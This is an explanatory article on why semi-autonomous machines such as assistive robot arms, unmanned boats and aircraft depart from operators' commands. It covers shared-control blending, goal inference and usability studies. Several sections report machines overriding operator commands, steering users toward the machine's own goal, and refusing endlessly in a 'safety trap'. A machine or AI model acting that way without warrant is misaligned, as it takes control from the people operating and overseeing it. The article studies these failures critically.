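# When a semi-autonomous machine departs from its operator's instructions: causes, detection and usability testing

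## What is the difference between what an operator wants, what they command and what the machine does?

A semi-autonomous machine carries out part of a task by itself while a person instructs it, supervises it or shares the controls with it. Examples include airliners on autopilot, unmanned boats, robot arms for people who cannot use their own, and AI agents, which are programs that use language models to operate a computer for someone. The person is called the operator, or the user if the machine is a software agent. Human factors, the study of how people use technical systems, covers how the person and machine work together, and much of this research goes back to the remote-controlled manipulators of the 1960s and 1970s.

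Semi-autonomous machines sometimes don't do what their operators tell them to. Often this is a malfunction, but refusing a command can also be the right behavior, as when a guide dog refuses, as it was trained to, to lead its handler into traffic. To build a machine that refuses in this way but doesn't malfunction, designers have to distinguish what the operator wants, what they command and what the machine does. People often lump these together when they talk about "instructions".

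Intent is the outcome the operator wants, which a machine cannot observe directly. The command is what the operator enters, such as a joystick movement, a waypoint on a chart or a typed request. The executed action is what the machine does after processing the command. That processing can be as simple as passing a signal to a motor or as complex as planning a whole route.

### Two cups and four cases

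The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) lists several robot arms for disabled people that are on the market, including the Dutch iARM, which users control with a joystick or an app. A woman using such an arm might have two cups on the table in front of her, tea on the left and cold coffee on the right, and want the tea.

Suppose the operator wants the tea on the left, not the coffee on the right. If she pushes the stick left and the arm goes left, her intent, her command and the executed action all match. If her hand jerks and the stick goes right, an arm that simply follows the stick will bring her the coffee, so the action matches her command but not her intent. Some arms also use software that estimates her goal from her gaze or her earlier movements, which engineers call intent inference. If her hand jerks right but the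 software estimates that she wants tea, the arm goes left, and the action matches her intent but not her command. If she correctly pushes left but the software estimates that she wants coffee, the arm goes right, and the action matches neither her intent nor her command.

A departure is an action the machine executes that differs from the operator's command. A mismatch is an action the machine executes or proposes that does not serve the operator's intent, whether or not it follows the command.

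| Case | At the table | Departure? | Mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good command followed | She pushes left, the arm fetches the tea | No | No |
| Slip followed | Her hand jerks right, the arm fetches the coffee | No | Yes |
| Helpful departure | Her hand jerks right, the arm fetches the tea | Yes | No |
| Harmful departure | She pushes left, the arm fetches the coffee | Yes | Yes |

The definition of a mismatch leaves out the command, so a followed slip counts as one and a helpful departure does not. The operator ends up with cold coffee after either a followed slip or a harmful departure. A tester who scored the arm on obedience would pass it for following her slip and fail it for correcting one. What she wants, what she commands and what the arm does can also all differ. If her hand jerks right and the arm, heading for neither cup, knocks over the milk, that is also a harmful departure.

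### What obedience costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, put a number on the trade. In their model a person knows their own preferences and a robot does not. At each step the person orders an action, which the robot may or may not carry out. People mostly order what is good for them, with errors: the probability of an order is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of the ordered action to the person and β measures how error-prone the person is. Close to β = 0 the person never slips, and at very high β the orders are random. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the value that the robot's action adds on average over the ordered one:

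Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

Whenever the robot obeys, it takes the same action as a blindly obedient robot would, so it can do better than that robot only by sometimes disobeying.

If the tea is worth 1, the coffee 0, and β is 2, the woman steers for the coffee about 38 times in 100. An obedient arm would then average 0.62, while an arm with a perfect estimate of her goal would average 1 by departing from her command in those 38 trials. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot acting on the best available estimate of a person's preferences never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the person never gives a wrong order.

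The proof makes a strong assumption, that the robot's model of the person is right. In simulations, robots whose model left out features that the person cared about could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Software that considers the cups' distance but not their contents might steer for the nearer coffee every time, for an average of 0 and a Δ of −0.62. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should one day decide intelligently when to follow orders, and that until then designers should err on the side of obedience. An arm that always obeys will never commit a harmful departure, but it will also carry out all of the operator's slips.

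### When refusing serves the operator

Researchers call the guide dog's refusal intelligent disobedience. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes five steps a machine would need to copy it. The machine must hold standing goals, such as the handler's safety, interpret the immediate command, infer the plan behind it, and check that plan against the goals. If they conflict, the machine must mediate by proposing another plan, asking a question or overriding the command.

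The five steps show that an operator can have an immediate goal and a more basic one. The handler wants to cross the road now and also wants to stay alive, and the refusal serves the second goal but prevents the first. Calling the refusal a helpful departure means ranking the second goal above the first. That ranking is easy when a car is coming, but many cases are less clear.

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, show how refusals that are each correct can together produce a failure. In their game, a leader proposes actions and a follower obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, neither moves. The leader can tell only whether an action immediately reaches the goal, while the follower can also tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The follower scores +1 for blocking a harmful action, −1 for blocking any other, and nothing for reaching the goal. If a safe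 path to the goal exists, optimal play by both reaches it in finite time. If none exists, the pair is in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where no available action reaches the goal and every harmless one leads to another position of the same kind. The follower can then keep scoring points by blocking harmful proposals forever, while the leader never reaches the goal. These results assume a static environment and a follower that never misjudges a hazard, neither of which holds for real machines.

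A bare refusal is only one way to depart from a command. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that decline orders, includes a scenario in which a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift it anyway, refuse and voice concern, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly. Only the last option stays within the safety limit and still gets the crate moved.

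The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for measures that give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements in line with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or obtain more input. This fallback is important because no weapon can detect an operator's intentions from the controls.

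### Supervisory control and shared control

How often each case arises, and how easy it is to recognise, depends on how the operator and the machine divide the work. In supervisory control, the operator sets goals and monitors while the machine carries out the steps. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on controlling a remote robot. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a US Army review, lists five roles for the supervisor, usually in this order: plan the task, instruct the machine, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from the result.

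Under supervisory control, the woman would tap the tea on a screen and wait. Her command would specify the cup but not the arm's path, grip or speed. If the arm brought the tea but swept her glasses off the table on the way, it would have followed her command without doing what she wanted, even though her hand never slipped. This failure is similar to a followed slip, but it comes from carrying out an incomplete command to the letter. The more an operator delegates, the more opportunities there are for it to happen.

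In shared control, the operator and the machine contribute to the same movement at the same time, whereas in traded control they take turns. Abbink and colleagues, who credit this distinction to Sheridan and Verplank, add that the joint action can differ from what either the operator or the machine would have produced alone. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses separate symbols for the user's command, the robot's command and the blend of the two that the robot executes. The user's intent is separate from all three, and the software has to infer it. A shared-control robot therefore normally departs slightly from the user's command, and a departure by itself is no reason for alarm.

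Researchers use the terms "shared control" and "shared autonomy" inconsistently. Some distinguish between them, but *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) uses them interchangeably. It dates "shared control" to NASA work in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to space robotics about twenty years later. Among the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that it surveys, the most common form of input was direct control through joysticks, keyboards and similar devices, with 54 papers.

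### In the loop and on the loop

An operator is in the loop when the machine waits for approval before it acts, and on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction between an "approver", who must consent to consequential actions, and an "observer", who has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. Operators of what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons are also on the loop. These weapons can select and engage targets without further input, but operators can override them, according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

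Being in the loop, where the operator approves an action before it can cause harm, is the safer position only if the approval is meaningful. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals among the open problems of the approver role. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. By its account, an operator who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect left the decision to the machine.

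An override is also a command, and it can be a bad one. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals. One worked for a company that let people abort its spacecraft's operations to increase trust in the system, but conceded that an abort at the wrong moment could put the whole operation at higher risk. Five interviews are too few to establish how common this is.

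### Ten levels of automation, and what one scale hides

In the loop and on the loop are two points on a longer scale, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, devised for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. In the later wording that Chen and colleagues reproduce, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The operator decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
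3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the operator approves.
6. It acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time.
7. It acts, then informs the operator as necessary.
8. It acts, and informs the operator only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the operator hears of it.
10. It acts alone and ignores the operator.

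At level 5, the operator acts as an approver. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the operator finds out, which matters a lot when the operator is responsible for stopping the machine.

The main objection came in part from Sheridan himself. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) covers which functions to automate as well as how far to automate them. The four functions in the model are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can have a high level of automation for one function and a low level for another, which a single number can't show.

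Two arms can both be rated level 5 even though only one can exclude the tea before the woman has any say. With the first arm, she picks a cup from a live camera picture and approves the grip that the software proposes. With the second, the software classifies everything on the table, picks a cup and asks for her approval. If it classifies the tea as a vase, it doesn't offer her the tea, and she approves or rejects the coffee without learning why the tea was left out.

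Single scales are still used despite the objection, probably because regulators and managers need something short. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents, traces such scales from Sheridan and Verplank through the levels of driving automation, then adopts the five levels proposed by Feng and colleagues. Those levels sort agents by the user's role, so they also do not show which function went wrong.

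### Who can see which case

The machine's software records both the command and the executed action, so it can detect a departure by comparing them. This comparison is arithmetic for a joystick but requires interpretation for a typed request. The software has no record of what the operator wanted, so it must estimate that to distinguish a good command from a slip, or a helpful departure from a harmful one. A wrong estimate may be what caused the harmful departure.

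An observer without access to the controls has less to go on, since they see only the movement. Mirsky points out that a machine that has merely misinterpreted an instruction can look rebellious from outside. An observer who set the task ("fetch the tea") and has the command log can tell all four cases apart, provided the operator adopted that goal.

Unlike the machine, the operator knows what she wanted, so she can see that coffee is a mismatch. It is much harder for her to tell whether her hand slipped or the software overruled her, because the arm makes the same movement either way. She may not notice a helpful departure at all, because she gets her tea even though she pushed the wrong way. Often she also can't see the machine's state, including the goal that the software has estimated and the operating mode it is in. Being wrong about the mode is called mode confusion. The European Data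 Protection Supervisor cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic stabiliser system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The pilots could feel that something was wrong, but with little insight into the system and inadequate training, they hesitated or struggled to override it, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

Abbink and colleagues propose a design rule for shared control that each party should perceive directly how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting for the outcome. A joystick that pushes back against the hand can provide this. With one, the woman would feel the arm pulling towards the coffee while she could still pull the other way.

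## How does a shared-control robot arrive at a movement its operator did not command?

Under shared control, the operator's command is only one input to the calculation that determines the robot's movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, trace the idea to 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's hand movements were imprecise. Assistive systems now usually repeat four steps while the robot runs. The software reads the command, infers the operator's goal, computes the movement it would make towards that goal by itself, and arbitrates, which means applying a rule for how much the command and the computed movement each contribute to the executed action.

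Something can go wrong at each step. Besides the slips and wrong guesses in the two-cup example, the software can plan an unsuitable route to the right goal, or the arbitration rule can give the machine's movement so much weight that the operator struggles to correct it.

### Averaging two commands

The most common arbitration rule is linear blending, a weighted average:

executed = a × machine + (1 − a) × operator

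The number a, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share. Suppose the woman with the two cups pushes her stick to the right while the software computes a movement straight ahead. In (right, ahead) coordinates, her command is (1, 0) and the machine's is (0, 1). With a = 0.5, the arm executes (0.5, 0.5), a diagonal that matches neither command. With a = 0.8, it executes (0.2, 0.8), which points 76 degrees away from her command.

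Blending two good movements can produce a bad one. If a milk jug stands in the way, the operator might steer round it to the right, (1, 1), while the software plans a path round it to the left, (−1, 1). An equal blend (a = 0.5) is (0, 1), which sends the arm straight into the jug. If the two commands point in exactly opposite directions, an equal blend cancels them out and the arm stops. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that some other command from the operator will then free the arm, unless the machine opposes every possible command with exactly the share of control needed to cancel it, or has full control and holds still.

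Letting go of the stick stops an arm under direct control, but under blending the machine's command of (0, 1) still counts when the operator's becomes (0, 0), so at a = 0.5 the arm keeps moving ahead at half speed. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, letting go is the intended way to hand over control. The machine's share never exceeds 0.8 while the user steers, and a user who wants the robot to take over gives no input. But an operator who lets go to stop the arm will see it continue towards the software's best guess at her goal.

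### Guessing the goal

The machine's half of the blend is only as good as the goal it aims for. Many systems estimate the goal with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each goal whenever a command arrives:

P(goal | command) ∝ P(command | goal) × P(goal)

Engineers usually calculate P(command | goal) with the same kind of formula as Milli and colleagues, in which the probability of a command falls exponentially as the penalty assigned to the route it implies increases.

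Suppose the tea on the left and the coffee on the right start at even odds, and each push to the right is four times as likely if the woman wants the coffee than if she wants the tea. After one push the odds are 4 to 1 for the coffee, so the software gives it a probability of 0.8. After two pushes the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 0.94. This works well if she wants the coffee, but the figures are the same if she wants the tea and is steering right only to get round the milk jug. If the machine's share of control equals this probability, it has 94 percent of the control when she turns left for the tea.

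Adding the jug to the model would fix this case, but the software will still count any movement made for a reason the model leaves out as evidence for one of the goals it includes. Dragan and Srinivasa encountered this problem when they took recordings of real users and changed the position of the object that the users had not been reaching for. Their predictor, which compared path lengths, sometimes wrongly favored the rightmost object. They caution that the users would have moved differently in the altered scenes, but they also attribute the errors to the model of human movement. For example, some users moved one joint at a time, and users avoided obstacles in different ways.

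A limited interface makes it harder for the robot to infer the user's goal. Some people with severe motor impairments control a robot by sipping and puffing on a straw, which lets them move it in only one or a few dimensions at a time. If two cups are equally far ahead, a command to move ahead doesn't indicate which one the user wants. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, had the software select the control mode in which the user's next movement would best distinguish the possible goals. In a pilot study with eight people, this significantly reduced the number of button presses.

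Bayesian inference can also become too certain. The update keeps adding evidence, so an operator who changes goals must work as hard to undo the old belief as she did to create it (Aronson and Short, 2024, *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*). In the example, ten pushes to the right bring the odds to about a million to one, and it would then take ten pushes to the left just to bring them back to even. The original method assumes that people don't change their goals.

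Aronson and Short propose multiplying the logarithm of the old odds by a constant between 0 and 1 at each step, so that older evidence counts for less. With a constant of 0.5, the odds would never exceed 16 to 1 however long she pushed right, and two pushes to the left would then bring the belief in the tea to 0.8. But the belief could then never exceed 0.94, even for a perfectly consistent user. Aronson and Short leave user testing to later work.

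Inferring the goal from the arm's path would also create a feedback loop. The machine's own assistance towards the coffee would count as evidence that the operator wants coffee, which would lead to more assistance. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) avoid this loop in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* by updating the estimate of the goal only from the operator's inputs.

### How much control a guess should earn

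A wrong guess does little harm if the machine's share of control is small. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore propose making the share depend on confidence in the prediction, an approach they call policy blending. One of their measures of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cutoff beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.75 when the hand is 10 centimetres from the coffee. This measure would make the jug problem worse, since the detour brings the hand close to the wrong cup.

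In one study, eight students steered a robot arm by moving their own arms in front of a sensor. The study compared two rules for turning the software's confidence about the student's goal into control of the arm. A timid rule raised the machine's share of control with confidence but never gave it full control. An aggressive rule gave the machine control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Each student used both rules on easy and hard grasps. In half of the tasks, the software had the right goal from the start. In the other half, it had the wrong one until the student steered close enough to the right object.

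Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds on average, hard grasps added 22.9, and the aggressive rule added 19.4. The last figure partly reflects how often the experiment made the software's predictions wrong. When the grasp was hard and the prediction right, every student was faster with the aggressive rule. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive assistance saves time overall if the prediction is wrong in less than 16 percent of cases. That threshold comes from eight people and one setup, so it would be risky to design another robot around it. But it shows how accurate a predictor may have to be before it is given control. Some students followed the aggressive arm's movement without realising that they were no longer controlling it, because it did what they had intended.

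In a longer follow-up journal paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded that arbitration should also depend on confidence in the user and on who the user is.

### Acting before the goal is clear

Policy blending picks the most likely goal and limits its assistance when confidence is low. This wastes time when one movement would help with every goal. For example, if an operator wants one of two cups and both are ahead of the robot's arm, moving the arm forward helps even when each cup is equally likely to be the goal.

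Javdani and colleagues built a method that exploits this. For each possible movement, the software estimates the remaining cost of reaching each goal, weights these costs by its belief in the goals, and prefers movements with a low total:

expected cost of a movement = Σ belief in goal × cost of reaching that goal after the movement

The method is called hindsight optimization because it chooses each action as though the true goal will become known at the next step. The quantity it minimizes also includes the squared difference between the executed action and the operator's command, which discourages large departures. When the robot's hand is directly between two equally likely goals, no movement helps with both, and assistance grows only as the operator's inputs favor one.

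Ten people with robotics experience, none of whom had used the system before, compared hindsight optimization with policy blending. They used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. Hindsight optimization was significantly faster (p = 0.006) and required less joystick input (p = 0.021), although participants' stated preferences leaned towards blending.

Some users who preferred blending had often given commands that opposed the assistance. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues calculated the assistance the software would have provided if it had been given the true goal. The user's commands sometimes opposed that too, because the software's way of reaching the object differed from the user's. Better goal prediction would not have removed this departure.

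Aronson and Short found a more basic limit in the method. If the software always executes the movement with the best expected value over its listed goals, no operator input can produce certain movements. In open space with two cups, the arm would move to the straight line between them whatever the operator did, and then stay on it. She could change where on the line the arm settled, but only by changing the software's estimate of which cup she wanted. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. Their analysis shows how much depends on the penalty for departing from the command, but because it leaves that penalty out, it understates the control an operator would have with the version that Javdani and colleagues tested.

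### Putting a price on disagreement

The systems described so far try to infer the operator's goal and help her reach it. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot with information that the operator lacks, for example that one of two bottles is too heavy. When two people carrying a table pull in opposite directions, the table stays put, so each has a reason to give way. A joystick user can't block the robot like this, because her input moves nothing unless the software passes it on. A robot designed only to complete the task well would therefore always go for the better bottle, whatever she commanded.

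Nikolaidis and colleagues counter this with an explicit penalty. Their robot receives 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, and loses 0.32 at each step where it appears to be pursuing a different goal from the operator. The better bottle is worth one extra point, so ignoring the discount on later rewards, the robot still gains slightly after three steps of open disagreement (a loss of 0.96) but not after four (1.28). The robot also estimates how likely the operator is to switch to its goal, and keeps pursuing that goal if the operator seems willing to switch but otherwise adopts the operator's.

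In the experiment, 51 people each cleared two bottles off a table three times. They chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then set the software to treat the other one as the better goal. With the robot that weighed disagreement, 12 of 16 people switched to the other bottle at least once, and 9 did so on the last trial. With a robot that followed people's preferences, 2 of 17 switched. People placed more trust in the robot that weighed disagreement than in one that always went for its own goal (p = 0.010), and about as much as in the one that followed their preferences.

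The experiment is less clear about whether the robot's influence serves the operator. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and one was "better" only in the software's scoring. Participants who switched had no visible reason apart from the robot's behavior. This influence is useful if the robot is right about the heavy bottle, but it would also lead a compliant operator away from a good choice if the robot were wrong.

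### Treating a command as a slip

A machine can also depart from a command because its software classifies the command as unintended. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, distinguish the physical action a user intends, such as a soft puff, from the one the interface measures. Sip-and-puff devices are prone to mismatches between the two because breath is hard to regulate and the same straw controls both movement and changes of mode.

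Their software combines the probability of each action at this point in the task with the probability of the measured puff if the user wanted that action. The second probability is based on tests of how well each person remembers which breath triggers which action and how accurately they produce that breath.

Suppose a soft puff moves the robot ahead and a hard puff changes its mode. For one user, 30 percent of intended soft puffs register as hard, and 90 percent of intended hard puffs register correctly. A puff registers as hard when the software assigns a probability of 0.9 to her wanting to move ahead and 0.1 to her wanting to change mode. The weights are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for an intended soft puff and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for an intended hard puff, so the odds are 3 to 1 that she meant to puff softly. If the software had assigned the two actions equal probability beforehand, the same reading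 would have given odds of 3 to 1 that she meant to puff hard.

The software steps in only if its inferred command differs from the measured one and its uncertainty is below a threshold. It can then block or replace the measured command. Gopinath and colleagues compared both options against no assistance in 360 trials, in which ten people steered a simulated robot along set paths with a 50-second limit. Replacing commands gave the shortest times, a higher success rate and a lower reported workload. Blocking them gave the longest times, because users had to work out the right command themselves. In successful trials, users made the optimal five mode changes with either option, but up to three times as many without assistance.

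These results come from a task in which the software had the set path and the best sequence of mode changes, so its expectations were nearly always right. In a kitchen, a user may change mode for a reason the software has no record of. The software does the same calculation whether it is replacing a slip, which is helpful, or a deliberate command, which is harmful.

### Agreeing on position but not on rotation

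Using a single share *a* assumes that the operator and the machine agree or disagree as a whole. *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation* (Bowman and Zhang, 2023) describes a common case of partial disagreement, in which the operator's intended hand position matches the machine's but the angle differs. For example, the operator might want to grasp an object from the side while the machine's plan is to grasp it from above.

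Say the woman wants the arm to approach the tea without turning its hand. Her stick is imprecise, and her command, written as (approach, turn), is (0.5, 0). The machine's is (1, 1). The ideal result is (1, 0), with the machine's approach and her angle. A single share can't produce it:

| Machine's share | Executed (approach, turn) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | (0.5, 0) | Her angle, but no help with the approach |
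| a = 0.5 | (0.75, 0.5) | Some help, and an unwanted turn |
| a = 1 | (1, 1) | Full help, and the full unwanted turn |
| 1 for approach, 0 for turn | (1, 0) | What she wants |

Standard methods make this worse near the object, where operators often begin to adjust the angle. They raise the machine's share of control as the hand gets close, so the machine takes over the rotation just because the position is nearly right. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes one remedy, which is to divide the dimensions in advance, for example by having the human control position and the robot control orientation. Bowman and Zhang instead compute a separate share for each of the six dimensions of position and rotation, based on how far the operator and the robot have progressed in that dimension and an estimate of how willing the operator is to accept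 help there.

Ten volunteers moved kitchen utensils from a holder to a bin, completing 90 runs in total with each method. Runs were faster with separate shares than with a single one (p = 0.014), but the difference in success rate was not significant (p = 0.092). The executed actions also followed the operator's direction more closely (p < 0.001), as expected of a method that returns control to the operator where the operator and robot disagree. The gain in speed is better evidence that the operators' preferred angles were worth following.

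### When the goal is not on the list

Most of these methods need a list of possible goals. If the operator's goal is not on the list, every update of the belief raises confidence in some wrong goal. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* tested this with 18 people, who had to grasp an object behind and between two others. One version of the assistance listed only the two objects in front. Because the target was close to both, the software always had high confidence in one of the wrong objects, and participants did significantly worse than with no assistance. One said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Participants could finish the task only because the 0.8 cap left them some control.

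Another version built its list from a camera on the robot's hand, treating the centre of each visible object as a possible goal. It was significantly faster on this task than the version with the incomplete list and required less effort. But it could only add objects that the camera could see, and it still assumed that a goal is a place to move the hand to.

General robot models drop the list altogether. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a typed instruction and produces movements directly, after training on many tasks. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blended an operator's commands with those of one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. One of their arbitration rules sets the machine's share by the angle θ between the two commands:

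a = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

The machine's share is 0.998 if the commands point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.002 if they point in opposite directions. The rule needs no estimate of the goal. It also counters the danger of confidence-based blending, because the machine contributes less the harder the operator steers against its direction. When the operator gives no input, the model has full control.

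In simulation, Zhou and colleagues used ten tasks in which they had swapped objects or changed the instruction from what the model had trained on:

| Who controls the arm | Success | Mean time | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15.0% | 30.7 s | 0% |
| Operator alone | 98.8% | 46.0 s | 100% |
| Equal blend when the operator steers | 92.6% | 11.1 s | 10.8% |
| Operator takes over when steering | 93.2% | 13.2 s | 11.7% |
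| Share set by agreement | 97.4% | 13.0 s | 30.0% |

In 20 trials of each of three tasks on a real arm, the model alone succeeded 50, 25 and 5 percent of the time. When the share of control was set by agreement, the success rates were 100, 100 and 95 percent. An operator working alone succeeded every time, so on the real arm sharing control mainly reduced the operator's work, cutting their input by 30 to 50 percent.

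The large differences between the model alone and the shared versions are convincing, but the smaller differences between arbitration rules are not. One operator performed all the trials in each benchmark, and in these simulations the agreement rule was tested with a gamepad and the other two with a keyboard.

The model can also go to the wrong place even when an explicit instruction gives it the right goal. When Zhou and colleagues moved a packet of cream cheese at least 15 centimetres from its usual position, the model's success rate fell to 22.9 percent, and it sometimes reached for the place where the packet had been in training. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that equal blending can fail when the model is confidently wrong, and they recommend the agreement and takeover rules for such cases.

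Under all three rules, the gripper still closes if either the operator or the model commands it to. An operator who has taken over the arm can steer it away from the wrong cup, but she can't keep the gripper open while the model is closing it.

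## Why do autonomous vehicles and aircraft depart from the plan they were given?

Many departures by unmanned boats and airliners come from rules that the software's designers wrote in advance to settle what the plan leaves open. These machines spend much of their time under supervisory control, in which the operator enters a route or selects an autopilot setting and the machine then works by itself for minutes or hours. A few points on a map don't specify how sharply to turn, how much fuel to use or what to do about a branch in the water, so the software follows its rules. The operator of a shared-control arm, by contrast, steers it continuously and can start correcting a wrong movement as soon as she sees it.

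### A field study of unmanned boats

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?*, studied this in practice in China. They spent three months at one company and interviewed nine people: three control engineers, four solution architects, who provide algorithms and coordinate projects, and two end users. They also observed field operations for 48 hours, focusing on three missions.

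In one mission, the operator steered a boat along the shore to mark out an area, and the boat then followed a spiral route through it on its own to map harmful algae. In another, the operator steered along the banks of a river about 10 metres wide, keeping 2 metres from the edge, while searching sonar images for hidden pipes. In the last, a survey near new construction, the operator steered back and forth across the channel in lines 5 metres apart.

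Two of the three missions were therefore steered by hand, and most of what the study reports about departures comes from the interviews. Interviewees recalled nine cases involving floating debris, for example, but we can't calculate a rate without the total number of trips. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, that people may misremember, and that they did not fully account for weather and currents. The study is good evidence that certain departures happen, but weak evidence of how often. Peng and colleagues conclude that current usability methods alone are insufficient for these boats, but they did not run a standard usability test for comparison.

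### Leaving the line to save energy

Operators usually set waypoints, which the software joins with straight lines. A boat can't follow the corners of such a route exactly, because it can't turn on the spot. Its turning radius is

R = V/ω

where V is its speed and ω its rate of turn in radians per second. At 12 knots (6.2 metres per second) and 10 degrees (0.17 radians) per second, the radius is about 35 metres.

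The software also allows departures that the boat could avoid. One architect told Peng and colleagues that a boat may stray a set distance from the planned line before it has to correct its course, for example 20 metres at 12 knots or 15 metres at 10 knots, as long as its energy use stays in the best range. Slowing down and speeding up again uses a lot of power, so the software tends to choose a wider turn or a slightly longer route.

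Whether this is a mismatch depends on the task. An operator patrolling a lake may not care about a 20-metre error. In the construction survey, an error of more than 1 metre could make the data useless, and 20 metres is four survey lines away. A boat with the patrol tolerance would ruin the survey even though it was working as designed.

*Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner and colleagues, 2006) explains this kind of conflict in US Navy planning software. Experts sometimes questioned the software's plans and had difficulty understanding how it had produced them. The paper distinguishes between explicit goals, which the operator enters; implicit goals, which the operator has but doesn't enter; and pre-programmed goals, which come with the software. For example, an operator might enter "identify threats in this region" and also want to avoid alerting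 the enemy, while the software is programmed to minimise fuel consumption. The software may then choose the route that uses the least fuel, which the operator thinks is wrong because it could alert the enemy.

They predict that designing the display around operators' requests would make the problem worse, because operators would ask for information about their own goals and leave out the fuel. Their prototype instead draws boundaries on the map for everything that threatens the mission, including the vehicle's limited range, and lets the operator open a boundary to see what produced it. Some groups of experts praised features that others criticised. The theory predicts harsh criticism of exactly the features that show pre-programmed goals, so these reactions can't show whether the display is good. Finding out would require testing whether operators understand plans better with it.

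### How a branch becomes a wall

Several of the other departures involve the artificial potential field, a common method of avoiding obstacles. The software calculates a pull towards the next waypoint and a push away from each nearby obstacle, adds them, and steers in the direction of the total. This lets a boat avoid obstacles without a prepared route around them.

Suppose a branch lies across a channel, between a boat and its waypoint. The pull has a constant strength of 1. The push starts when the branch is 4 metres away and grows as the distance r shrinks:

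push = 4(1/r − 1/4)/r²

| Distance to branch | Pull forward | Push back | Total forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 m | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 2 m | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.38 m | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 m | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The boat stops about 1.4 metres from the branch and stays there, because the push is stronger than the pull closer in and weaker farther out. An experienced operator would have slowed down and continued through it. One architect told Peng and colleagues that the system treats floating branches as "impassable walls". The researchers attribute this more to software that applies the same cautious rule to every object than to the sensors, which detect and locate the branch.

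To fix this, the designers would have to cap the push from branches at less than the pull. Only weakening the push wouldn't work, because it grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. If they replaced the 4 at the front of the formula with 0.4, the boat would still stop about 0.7 metres away. The software would also need to recognise branches reliably, since a boat that mistook a rock for a branch would ram it.

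A boat can also halt in front of an open gap. Suppose it is heading for the middle of a 2-metre gap between two bridge pilings, each with the same push as the branch. The sideways parts of the two pushes cancel out, but the backward parts add up. About 1.2 metres before the gap, each piling pushes the boat back with a force of 0.5, and the two forces together equal the pull. Interviewees reported three cases of boats needing help in channels less than one and a half times as wide as the boat.

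Interviewees also described boats circling endlessly in patchy kelp. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the kelp's uneven density. As the boat moves, different patches come within range, so the direction of the total force keeps changing.

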